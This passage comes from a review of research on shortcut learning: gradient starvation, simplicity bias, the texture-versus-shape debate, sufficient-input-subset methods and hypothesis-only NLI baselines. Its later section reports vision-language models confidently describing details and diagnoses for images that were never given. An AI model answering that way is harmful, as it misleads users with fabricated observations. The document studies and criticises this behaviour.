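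*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. It considered a class in which every example contains one feature and only some contain another, and showed that the frequent feature slows the learning of the rare one. Pezeshki and colleagues defined the effect more generally, saying that one feature starves another if increasing the strength of the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. A feature's strength depends on both the data and the network. They proved that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength, in a two-class problem with a very wide network that behaves almost like a linear function of its weights.

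Their simplest demonstration uses points in a plane that form two interlocking crescents. A network with 500 hidden units learns a curved boundary that follows the crescents. If the researchers move the crescents just far enough apart for a straight line to fit between them, the network learns to use only the horizontal position, which is now enough to separate them. The vertical position is still as informative as before. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods against overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

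Pezeshki and colleagues' remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises the square of the network's output, which discourages very confident answers. On Colored MNIST it raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. The new network still used colour. When the researchers erased the digits and left only the colours, it scored 9.4%, the same as the ordinary network. But it had also learned shape, and was unsure enough about colour for shape to outweigh it. The researchers tuned every method on the test data in this experiment, so the 68.4% shows what is possible more than what an engineer could expect. They also point out that starvation can be useful, because ignoring weaker features may protect a network from overfitting if the strong feature remains reliable.

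### When the core feature is sufficient

In some tasks the core feature determines the label completely. Researchers use CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to train networks to recognise blond hair. The label depends only on the hair, not on the person's sex, but blond men make up only 0.85% of the training images. Pezeshki and colleagues trained an ordinary network that classified 94.6% of all test images correctly, but only 40.4% of the images of blond men.

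Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked why networks rely on a shortcut when they could bring their loss to zero with the core feature alone (*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*). They built 1,000 training examples of 300 numbers each. The first number is a shortcut of size 10 whose sign matches the label 90% of the time. The second is the core feature, which is the label itself (1 or −1), and the other 298 are random noise. In the test data, the shortcut matches the label only 10% of the time.

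A linear model trained on these examples reached 100% accuracy in training but less than 40% on the test, even after 50,000 passes through the data. Its training loss was about a billionth, so the low test accuracy was not caused by a failure to fit the training data. Test accuracy was about 90% on examples where the shortcut was right and about 30% where it was wrong. The model had used the shortcut for most training examples and the noise to memorise the rest.

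Puli and colleagues attribute this to gradient descent's bias toward the max-margin solution. When a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, training with the logistic loss gradually approaches this solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights among those that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

A rough calculation shows why the classifier with the smallest weights may rely on the shortcut. Suppose that the shortcut is wrong in only five of 1,000 examples and that there are 500 noise inputs. Using only the core feature takes a weight of 1, so the sum of squared weights is 1. A weight of 0.2 on the shortcut instead gives 995 examples a margin of about 2 and adds only 0.04 to the sum, but it leaves the other five with a margin of −2. Each of those five has its own random pattern of noise, so small weights spread over the 500 noise inputs can raise all five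 margins by 3 while barely changing the others. These weights add about 0.09, which brings the sum to 0.13, about an eighth of the sum for the core feature alone.

Their theorem covers cases like this one, where the shortcut is large, its exceptions are few and there is enough noise for the model to memorise them. With high probability, the max-margin solution then depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature and gets at least half of the new exceptions wrong. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples, when engineers would not normally worry about memorisation.

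If the preference comes from unequal margins, equalising them should remove it. Puli and colleagues proved that in their linear problem, with fewer inputs than examples, a model that gives every training example exactly the same margin must use only the core feature. They then designed loss functions that fall as the margin grows to a threshold and rise beyond it. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird, worst-group accuracy was 70.8% with ordinary training and 75.9% to 80.5% with the four new losses. On CelebA, it was 72.8% with ordinary training and 79.4% to 82.8% with the new losses.

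Each figure is the average of only two runs, and the baseline is sensitive to tuning. On the worst group in CelebA, ordinary training reached 72.8% for Puli and colleagues but 40.4% for Pezeshki and colleagues. Puli and colleagues found that the learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) could change the worst-group score by more than 20 points, so a single score partly reflects how carefully someone tuned the network.

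The two groups disagree about the cause. Spectral decoupling also works on the linear problem, but Puli and colleagues report that this problem violates an assumption behind the theory of gradient starvation, so the theory can't explain the success. They argue that the penalty works because it evens out the margins. Both accounts still include the saturating push, because it lets a network leave its margins unequal with almost no increase in loss.

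### Preferring the simpler cue

Simplicity, like size, can give a cue an advantage. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. If every positive example has a value above zero and every negative example a value below it, one piece is enough. If the classes alternate in five bands, or "slabs", the boundary needs four.

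Their main data set had 50 inputs: one simple cue and 49 five-slab cues. Any one of the 50 predicts the label perfectly. To find out which cues a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a cue's values across the test examples, which breaks its link with the label. They then measured the network's AUC, which is 0.5 at chance and 1.0 when the classes are perfectly separated. Shuffling the simple cue reduced the AUC to 0.5, while shuffling all 49 others left it at 1.0. The network had used only the simple cue, even though networks learn five-slab cues quickly when nothing simpler is available.

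The result was the same with images that placed a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. The network relied on the digit, and swapping the cars and trucks made no difference. Such a network could classify 10,000 test images correctly without using any difference between a car and a truck. It may still have learned some of those differences, because researchers have found features of the real objects inside models that rely on other cues.

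Shah and colleagues also made the simple cue unreliable by placing 10% of the examples in a narrow zone where it does not predict the label. A model that uses only this cue can be right at most 95% of the time, while a model that uses any slab cue could be right 100% of the time. Networks still relied on the simple cue alone, which reduced their accuracy even on data from the same source as the training data. Neither combining several networks nor training on deliberately perturbed inputs removed this preference for the simple cue.

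How far this extends to ordinary photographs is uncertain. Shah and colleagues presented the wider claim as a conjecture. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, observed that such demonstrations used partly artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a feature, and features are easier to identify when the experimenter has put them there. Puli and colleagues add that simplicity cannot explain their result, because both cues are linear. They also argue that simplicity describes the start of training but does not explain why a network fails to learn the better cue later.

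### Predictive power and availability

Later work separated how well a cue predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it. Hermann and Lampinen found in 2020 that networks given two equally predictive image features tended to represent one more strongly, usually the one that a linear rule could more easily read out of the untrained network. In some cases, a network relied on a less predictive cue because its relation to the label was linear. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues called ease of extraction "availability" and varied it independently of predictive power.

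Each example in their data starts as two numbers, a shortcut value and a core value. The researchers draw each number from a bell curve, centred on opposite sides of zero for the two classes. The distance between the centres determines how often the sign of a number gives the right label. They then multiply each number by its own scaling factor, turn each result into a vector along a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and add the two vectors. A larger factor makes a cue more available without making it more informative.

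A good classifier should use both cues, so Hermann and colleagues measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than the best possible classifier would. If the core value is right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, the best rule in their set-up gives the core value about 2.5 times as much weight. When the researchers scaled up the shortcut to make it more available, networks relied on it more than the best rule does. They preferred the shortcut when the two cues were equally predictive and, with enough scaling, even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks had a stronger bias toward the shortcut.

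Linear models had little bias in these experiments, but Puli and colleagues' linear model relied heavily on a shortcut. The results probably differ because Hermann and colleagues' examples contain only the two cues. Puli and colleagues' model needed hundreds of noise inputs to memorise the cases the shortcut got wrong, and without those inputs it would have had to use the core feature.

Hermann and colleagues then turned the two numbers into the colours of a circle and a square, and trained a standard image network, ResNet-18, on the pictures. The network relied more on the circle's colour when the circle was larger, and when the circle was four times the size of the square, the network was biased towards the circle even if the square was the better predictor. This may help explain why networks use backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the animal does. But availability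 can't depend on area alone, because the spike that misled Ibarra and colleagues' network was only one reading out of 150. The spike was always in the same place, so a single weight could detect it.

Availability is also harder to measure outside such constructions. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that its measure of a shortcut's availability rose when the shortcut correlated more strongly with the label, so predictive power and availability are not fully separate there. When a data set contained several shortcuts, the measure could also miss one that the network learned later than another.

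### Whether the shortcut keeps its lead

The cue that a network learns first need not dominate at the end of training. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained a network on a version of Colored MNIST and found that it learned colour rapidly at first, but the digit later became dominant. The network learned colour faster at first because colour accounted for 25.4% of the variation among the images, compared with 16.6% for digit class. Adding random noise to the images made the network rely more on the colour shortcut.

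They model training as an evolutionary game. Each training example is a player that can push the network towards either the core feature or the shortcut, and its payoff is the resulting fall in its own loss. The strategy with the higher payoff spreads, though players occasionally switch at random. In the long run, the shortcut strategy takes over if the network computes every update from all examples together (full-batch training), but the core strategy takes over if it computes each update from a small random group (mini-batch training, the usual practice). Roughly speaking, players that push towards the core feature do badly while they are outnumbered in the whole population, but some small groups will by chance contain many of them.

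The theory makes strong assumptions. It uses squared error instead of cross-entropy, treats mini-batches only approximately, and assumes that the network has already formed separate parts for the two features. The experimental support is also modest. Full-batch and mini-batch training both reached 100% training accuracy, and they scored 97.10% and 98.06% respectively on new data from the same source. However, the examples' influence on the network's weights changed in the predicted direction, from grouping by colour to grouping by digit. This change and the effect of tuning on CelebA suggest that reliance on a shortcut depends partly on how engineers run the training.

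### Rival definitions of a shortcut

"Shortcut" does not mean the same thing in all these experiments. Under a causal definition, a feature is a shortcut if its correlation with the label is not causal and may therefore break when the mechanism behind the data changes. Grass is a shortcut for recognizing cows in this sense, since a farmer's decision links the two. But applying the definition requires knowing the mechanism, and the direction of cause and effect may not be enough to identify a shortcut. In Puli and colleagues' procedure, the computer draws the label first and derives both cues from it. The cues differ only in whether their link to the label will change.

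Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, instead use conditional independence. They split the input into a core part and a spurious part, where the spurious part adds information about the target during training but adds none once the model is in use. Their task was to predict which of two optimisation programs would do better on a problem. Both programs use only the ranking of candidate solutions, not the size of the differences between them, so stretching the scale of the values doesn't change the outcome. A model that used all the available features had an R² (the share of variation it accounts for) of 0.85 on the original problems and 0.23 on stretched ones. A model restricted to features that stretching does not affect scored 0.45 on both, so the additional features were useful during training but misleading on the stretched problems.

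Colour in Colored MNIST meets only the first half of this definition. In training, it carries information that the digit lacks, because a quarter of the labels contradict the digit and colour helps to predict them. But colour is still informative in the test data. It agrees with the label only 10% of the time there, so a model could score 90% by reversing the colour rule. The shortcut in Puli and colleagues' data does not meet the first half, because the core feature already determines the label and the shortcut adds no information, even in training. The model still depends on the shortcut and fails as a result.

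Li, Gai and Zhang define a shortcut relative to another feature and to a particular model. To compare colour with digit class, they use two kinds of image pairs. Pairs of the first kind differ in colour but have the same digit class, and so the same true label, such as a red 3 and a green 4. A model that classifies by colour gives these two images different answers. Pairs of the second kind have the same colour but differ in digit class, such as a red 3 and a red 7, and the model gives both images the same answer. For each kind, the researchers compute how often the model gives both images the same answer, minus how often the images have the same true label. For this model, the result is −1 for the first kind and +1 for the second. Colour is a shortcut relative to digit class because the result is lower for the pairs that differ in colour. The bias is half the difference between the two results,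 which is 1 here.

This definition covers Puli and colleagues' example and requires no causal knowledge, but it is very broad. Li, Gai and Zhang prove that if a core feature exists and a model's accuracy is above zero but below 100%, some feature is a shortcut relative to that core feature. Any two-valued property of the input can be a feature, even the model's own answer. Under this definition, saying that a model uses a shortcut may therefore mean little more than that it makes mistakes.

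### The dispute over texture

In the best-known experiment with competing cues, Geirhos and colleagues (2019) used style transfer to make pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the surface of a clock. They showed these to people and to convolutional neural networks, which build up their features from small patches of an image. The networks had been trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. People mostly named the shape, while the networks mostly named the texture. Many researchers concluded that such networks are biased towards texture.

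Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raised several objections to the pictures and the procedure. The "texture" often included colours and recognisable pieces of outline, so a network that chose it was not necessarily responding to texture. It covered the background as well as the object, which gave it a larger area than the shape. An earlier study that Hermann and colleagues describe supports this objection, because networks classified by shape more often when researchers faded the texture in the background. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

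Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead of making two compete. They took 50 photographs from each of 16 categories and made four altered versions of each photograph. Cutting a picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts its overall shape, and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up local shape, such as the outline of an ear. A smoothing filter that preserves edges weakens texture, and converting to grey removes colour. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The table shows the share of the original accuracy that remained after each change.

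| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP (trained on images and text) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic network kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was weakened but only 28% when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training considerably reduces this reliance.

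The two figures are not directly comparable, because the changes differ in strength. By the researchers' measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture in place, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape, so a stronger filter might have done more damage. The low score on shuffled pictures is better evidence, because shuffling leaves the texture inside each piece untouched, and a network that needed only texture should have scored well. It is still not conclusive, since shuffling also creates artificial edges that were absent from the training pictures. Further tests that suppressed two cues at once support the researchers' interpretation, as networks did best when only shape remained, worse with only texture and very badly with only colour.

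The original finding and the new one can both be true because the experiments test different things. Putting two cues in conflict shows which one the network follows, but not whether it could use the other. Removing a cue shows whether the network can manage without it. If it can, it may be relying on another cue that carries the same information, and might still have followed the missing cue in a conflict. A network could therefore classify Geirhos and colleagues' pictures by texture and still recognise most photographs with their texture blurred. Shah and colleagues' shuffling test avoids part of this ambiguity because it removed the simple cue and the others in turn. The network failed without the simple cue and did just as well without the others. But the test requires data in which the experimenter can exchange one cue and leave the rest intact, which is rarely possible with photographs.

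The cues a network relies on also depend on the subject of the images. Burgert and colleagues trained the same type of network, ResNet-50, on five medical and five satellite or aerial data sets. Disrupting shape reduced accuracy less on these sets than on ordinary photographs. Removing colour greatly reduced accuracy on most of the medical sets, except for chest X-rays, which are already grey. Weakening texture reduced accuracy most on the satellite and aerial images, where a category such as farmland or housing is often a repeated pattern without its own outline. Texture may be the core feature in those images, so a network that relies on it is not necessarily taking a shortcut.

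## Classifying with most of the input removed

Burgert and colleagues weakened one or two cues at a time. Other researchers delete nearly the whole input and check whether the classifier still gives the same answer. If it does, the remaining part is sufficient for that answer. This does not show that the classifier relies on that part, meaning that its answer depends on it when the rest of the input is present. For example, a classifier that can recognise a cow from either the grass alone or the animal alone does not need the grass when the animal is also visible.

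### Judging two sentences from one

Early experiments of this kind used text. In natural language inference, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Although the question makes little sense without the premise, the classifier correctly labelled 67.0% of the test examples in SNLI, a large collection based on photo captions. Always giving the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI, which covers more kinds of writing, the classifier scored 52% to 54%, against about 35% for the most common label.

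In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same test on ten data sets. On six of them, their model clearly did better than always guessing the most common label. On one of those six, it also beat the best published result for models given both sentences.

The clues came from the habits of the people who wrote the examples. Paid workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. They often made contradictions by using "nobody" or "no", or by claiming that someone was asleep. They made neutral sentences by adding a purpose, and entailments by replacing a precise word with a vague one such as "outdoors". Language models have similar habits. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers given only the hypothesis could also label it when a language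 model had written it.

Gururangan and colleagues then split the test examples into those their hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the clues. But the second group contains only examples the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong, so a model that scores 72.7% there is probably using the premise as well.

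### The sufficient-input-subset algorithm

A photograph has no obvious half to delete, so an algorithm has to choose what to keep. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, proposed looking for a sufficient input subset, a minimal part of an input that keeps the model's confidence in its answer above a set level when the rest is masked. Most models can't accept an input with gaps, so the researchers replace each masked value with its average over the data set. The algorithm has three steps:

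1. Starting from the complete image, try masking each remaining pixel in turn. Permanently mask the one whose loss reduces the confidence least. Repeat until every pixel is masked, and record the order.
2. Restore the pixels in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the confidence reaches the set level. The restored pixels form one sufficient subset.
3. Mask that subset in the original image and repeat the first two steps with the pixels outside it. Stop when the remaining pixels can no longer reach the set level.

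Suppose a classifier divides a photograph into four parts and adds up their evidence for "cow". The score starts at −2, and the classifier adds 3 for grass, 2.5 for a cow's head, 1 for its legs and 0.2 for the sky. A masked part adds nothing. The confidence is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), which is 0.99 for the complete picture. The first round masks the sky, the legs, the head and finally the grass. Restoring the grass gives a score of 1 and a confidence of 0.73. If the required confidence is 0.7, the grass is a sufficient subset by itself. In the second round, the head alone gives only 0.62, but the head and legs together give 0.82, so they form another sufficient subset. The sky alone gives 0.14, so the search ends.

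The first step continues until no pixels are left, because confidence can fall below the required level and rise again as more pixels are masked. The algorithm guarantees that removing any single pixel from the subset would take the confidence below that level. The subset may not be the smallest possible, because the algorithm never revisits its choice to mask a pixel.

Finding one subset takes about 525,000 runs of the network for a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, and would take about 4 billion for one of 299 by 299. Carter, Jain and colleagues therefore developed a faster version, Batched Gradient SIS, in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2021). It gives every pixel a mask value, 0 for visible and 1 for masked. A single gradient calculation then estimates how the network's confidence would change if each mask value rose slightly. The algorithm masks the 100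 pixels whose masking should lower the confidence least, recalculates the gradient, and repeats until it has masked every pixel. It then restores the batches in reverse order until the network is confident enough.

This takes about 900 gradient calculations for the larger picture. The result is always sufficient, because the algorithm checks it by running the network. But it may be larger than necessary, because the gradient estimates the effect of slightly masking one pixel, while the algorithm completely masks 100 pixels at once.

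### CIFAR-10 with 95% of the pixels masked

Carter and colleagues applied the original algorithm to CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour pictures in ten classes. They trained three types of convolutional network and looked at test pictures that a network classified with at least 99% confidence. On average, 2.2% to 2.5% of a picture's pixels, or 22 to 26 out of 1,024, were enough to keep the confidence at that level.

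They then kept the 5% of pixels (about 51) that the search had masked last in each picture, and blanked out the others. They tested the original networks on these fragments and trained new networks on fragments alone. For comparison, they kept a random 5% of the pixels.

| Training pictures | Test pictures | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
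| Complete | Selected 5% | 92.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| Complete | Random 5% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

The original networks classified the selected fragments almost as accurately as complete pictures and were, on average, slightly more confident about them. People did much worse. Four participants classified fragments of 100 pictures that the networks had got right, and were correct 19.2% of the time with 5% of the pixels, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with half. People classify about 94% of the complete pictures correctly. The comparison favours the networks because the search chose pixels that helped the networks, and a search for the 51 pixels most helpful to a person would probably choose others.

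Carter and colleagues call this behaviour overinterpretation: a classifier confidently assigns a class based on fragments of an image that mean nothing to a person. They argue that the fragments contain real statistical patterns, because networks trained only on fragments could classify fragments of new images.

That argument has a weakness, because the first network had to process the complete picture to choose the 51 pixels, and the search kept whatever supported the class it had predicted. The choice of pixels may therefore pass the first network's answer on to the second. Carter and colleagues' results for mixed pairs of networks fit this explanation. A ResNet20 trained on complete pictures scored 92.5%, but one trained and tested on fragments chosen by a ResNet18 scored 94.9%, close to the ResNet18's own accuracy. A ResNet18 that learned from a ResNet20's fragments dropped to 92.5%.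 In these pairs, accuracy depended more on which network chose the pixels than on which one learned from them.

Random fragments don't have this problem, because no network chose them. Networks trained on them reached 50% to 54% accuracy, about five times the rate of random guessing. This is firmer evidence that a few scattered pixels carry a lot of information about the label, though far from enough to reach 92%.

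### Border pixels in ImageNet

For ImageNet, Carter and colleagues used the batched version on Inception v3, a pretrained network. On average, 9.1% of a photograph was enough for 90% confidence. In one picture of a pizza, the sufficient pixels lay mainly on the edge of the plate and the table. The subset for a giant panda included bamboo, and those for a traffic light and a street sign consisted of sky. Across 1,000 photographs, the subsets were concentrated along the borders, although the main object is often near the centre. The researchers concluded that the network relies heavily on backgrounds.

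The search algorithm may be part of the reason the subsets favour the borders. When Carter and colleagues ran the batched version on CIFAR-10, it also favoured the edges, whereas the original algorithm had produced a different map for the same type of network. For ResNet20, the original algorithm favoured the bottom edge, but breaking ties between equally unimportant pixels at random moved the pattern towards the centre. The researchers replied that every subset is sufficient, whichever algorithm finds it. This is correct, but a picture can have many sufficient subsets, and the position of one does not show where most of the network's evidence is.

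The retraining results are also less striking than for CIFAR-10. A new Inception v3 trained on a selected 10% of each image's pixels scored 71.4%, compared with 77.2% for the original network on complete photographs. But a network trained on a random 10% reached 64.5%. When an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the network's top five, random pixels did slightly better than selected ones, 85.4% against 83.7%. A tenth of a 299-by-299 photograph is about 8,900 pixels, almost nine times as many as a whole CIFAR-10 picture has, so a random sample may still show the rough layout of the scene. Carter and colleagues tested people only on CIFAR-10, and based their claim that ImageNet fragments are unrecognisable on looking at examples.

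### Does the model rely on the fragment?

In the four-part example, grass alone gave a confidence of 0.73 in "cow". Suppose a picture shows a camel on grass, and the camel's head and legs count against "cow" as strongly as a cow's would count for it. The score is −2 + 3 − 2.5 − 1 + 0.2 = −2.3, and the confidence in "cow" falls to 0.09. The camel's features outweigh the grass, even though the grass alone would have been enough for the classifier to answer "cow". If someone masks the grass in the cow picture, the classifier still answers "cow" with a confidence of 0.85.

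Testing whether a model relies on a fragment therefore requires changing only the rest of the input or removing only the fragment. The algorithm's third step partly meets this requirement, because the model can no longer reach the required confidence once every subset in the collection is masked. On CIFAR-10, however, Carter and colleagues looked for only one subset per picture, so their results do not show whether the networks would have changed their answers without it.

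Another difficulty is that nearly blank pictures do not occur in the training data, so a network may respond to them in arbitrary ways. The search tries about half a million masked versions of each picture and keeps the pixels that preserve the network's confidence, so it could easily find patterns that work only for that network. A second ResNet18, trained the same way from a different random start, correctly classified only 25.8% of the fragments selected using the first. Carter and colleagues take this as evidence that the data contain many different patterns a network could learn to use. The low accuracy would also be expected if the fragments exploited quirks of the first network that matter only when most of the picture is missing.

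Training a new network on fragments makes them familiar to it, but also produces a different classifier. The ResNet20 that scored 92.5% on selected fragments scored 21.0% on complete images. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on fragments may not use the same features as one trained on complete images. Retraining shows at most what information is available in the data, and the selection problem limits even that conclusion.

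Text allows a more direct test, because a person can rewrite the premise and leave the hypothesis alone. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) trained the language model RoBERTa on SNLI. It scored 91% with both sentences and 70% with the hypothesis alone. They then took 300 examples that simple models could label from surface clues and edited each premise so that the correct label changed. For the hypothesis that a girl was riding her ox in a desert, they changed the setting in the premise from a green field to the Sahara, which changed the label from contradiction to entailment.

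A model that ignored the premise would have given the same answer as before the edit and been wrong. RoBERTa labelled about 73% of the edited examples correctly, compared with 16% for a model based on words and short phrases. RoBERTa had therefore learned to use the premise, even though the hypothesis alone was often sufficient. It did not use the premise reliably, however, and its accuracy was only 42% when the edit turned a neutral example into an entailment. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong hypothesis-only score is a reason to suspect that a full model ignores the premise but does not prove it.

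Their result does not hold for every task and data set. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the method to more tasks and data sets and found that models trained on complete inputs may still rely on clues in one part of the input.

### Questions about images that are not there

Vision-language models take images and text together, so leaving out the image removes most of the input. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models of 2025 this way: GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The six benchmarks were VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy), MedXpertQA-MM (medicine in general), MMMU-Pro (30 academic subjects), and Video-MMMU and Video-MME (both questions about videos). Each model received the usual questions and instructions without the images or video frames, and was not told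 that they were missing.

The researchers divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them and called the result the mirage score. The models' scores averaged 70% to 80%. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks near the top of that range.

These ratios are not corrected for lucky guesses. The VQA-RAD questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model that scores 70% with images could guess at random without them and still have a mirage score of 71%. The accuracies are easier to interpret. Asadi and colleagues report how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images on three benchmarks, which gives the following percentages.

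| | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, no images | 43.8% | 44.9% | 32.1% |
| MicroVQA, with images | 61.5% | 63.5% | 68.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, no images | 43.9% | 49.2% | 37.9% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, with images | 65.5% | 65.9% | 77.8% |
| MMMU-Pro, no images | 47.9% | 49.6% | 44.6% |
| MMMU-Pro, with images | 76.0% | 68.0% | 81.0% |

Random guessing would score 20% on the first two benchmarks, which offer five options, and 25% on MMMU-Pro, which offers four. The models did much better than that without images, even on MMMU-Pro, whose designers had filtered out questions that text-only models could solve. But adding the images raised accuracy by 17 to 40 percentage points, so the models clearly used them for many questions. Asadi and colleagues state that accuracy without images was always greater than the gain from adding them, but this does not hold in their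 counts for Gemini-3-Pro on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, perhaps because those counts come from a separate run.

The most extreme result came from a model that could not process images. Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model released before the benchmark, was trained on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large collection of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. It ranked first on the hidden test set, ahead of all the large vision-language models, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. The comparison with radiologists was uneven because they had not studied 100,000 of the benchmark's own questions. Like the results from hypothesis-only classifiers, this result shows that the text contains enough clues for a high score. It does not show that the vision-language models used the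 same clues.

Asadi and colleagues asked GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models 200 questions about pictures that did not exist. Using GPT-5 to judge whether answers expressed doubt, they found that the models described visual details without doubt more than 60% of the time on average. Adding a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised this rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. Gemini-3-Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate in a missing picture. When asked 200 times to diagnose each of five kinds of missing medical image, it named diseases more often than it found nothing wrong or declined to answer.

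The researchers call this behaviour a mirage and distinguish it from openly guessing. In a further test, they told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess and an explanation. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without the warning in 23 of the 30 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two. Benchmark designers often ask a model to guess in order to find questions that don't need an image, so they may miss many such questions.

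Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model answering as though an image were present draws on hidden patterns that it does not use when guessing. The experiment can't confirm this, because the extra instruction may also have made the model more cautious or changed how it reasoned. The models may also have memorized some answers. The benchmarks are public, so their questions may be in the training data, and Gemini-3-Pro answered more accurately without images when the prompt named the benchmark.

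### Whether the fault lies in the data

As Carter and colleagues emphasise, a cue that predicts the labels of new test examples is a valid statistical pattern in the benchmark. A model that uses it makes no statistical error. On this view, the fault lies with whoever collected the data or whoever assumed the benchmark tested something else. The model may still fail when the pattern changes, as X-ray classifiers have in hospital studies.

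Some of the cues also reflect real knowledge. A doctor who knows which diseases are common can often answer a question about an X-ray from the patient's history. Gururangan and colleagues point out that "animal" predicts entailment partly because every dog is an animal, a fact that a model should learn. They also warn that deleting the easy examples can create new cues. If someone removes every contradiction containing "no", the word will indicate that an example is not a contradiction.

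Asadi and colleagues nevertheless propose cleaning benchmarks by deleting questions, a method they call B-Clean. Every model under comparison first answers all the questions without images. The researchers remove any question that at least one model got right, then test the models with images on the remaining questions. They can also train a text-only model on the benchmark and remove whatever it answers correctly. Without this optional step, cleaning for three models removed 77.0% of MicroVQA, 74.3% of MedXpertQA-MM and 75.3% of MMMU-Pro.

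A large part of this loss may be due to chance, because B-Clean cannot distinguish lucky guesses from answers based on real clues. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions, or 58% with four options.

The remaining questions are also biased, because the models guessed wrong on all of them from the text alone. On the cleaned MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with images, down from 61.5% on the full benchmark and below the 20% expected from random guessing. This suggests that the text was still influencing its answers and that cleaning had kept the questions where the text misleads it. Asadi and colleagues accept that the cleaned scores have no absolute meaning and recommend them only for comparing the models used in the cleaning. Even these comparisons are uncertain. The order of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks,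 but the change on MMMU-Pro depended on about five of 428 questions.

Carter and colleagues recommend better data too, but they also tried changing the training. They deleted a random 20% of the pixels from every picture during training and testing. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures fell by one to three points, while accuracy on blurred, noisy or otherwise damaged pictures rose by five to six. The networks also needed more pixels to reach the same confidence. The researchers suggest that the deletions disrupt misleading patterns. But training with missing pixels might help a network handle noise even if small fragments hadn't caused the earlier errors, so the gain is only indirect evidence that they had.

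### One failure or two

Cleaning the text may not be enough. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) argue that mirages have two causes. Sometimes a model answers from the wording of the question and ignores the picture, which they call "textual biases". At other times the wording reveals little, and the model forms an internal representation of a false image and answers from that, which they call "spurious images". They argue that better questions would reduce only textual biases.

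The researchers studied two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, including cases where an image was present. An answer given with the image counted as a mirage if the model gave the same answer in very similar words without it. It counted as a non-mirage if the model, when run without the image, said it could not tell. They reworded each question four times and looked for pairs of wordings where one produced a mirage and the other did not. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict this label from a model's internal activity.

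Probes trained on these pairs were right 57% to 75% of the time when they used the activity passed from layer to layer while the image was present. Probes that used the difference between the activity with and without the image were right 71% to 97% of the time. These higher figures partly follow from the researchers' definition of a mirage, which is based on how similar the two responses are. A model that writes nearly the same response twice will tend to have similar activity both times.

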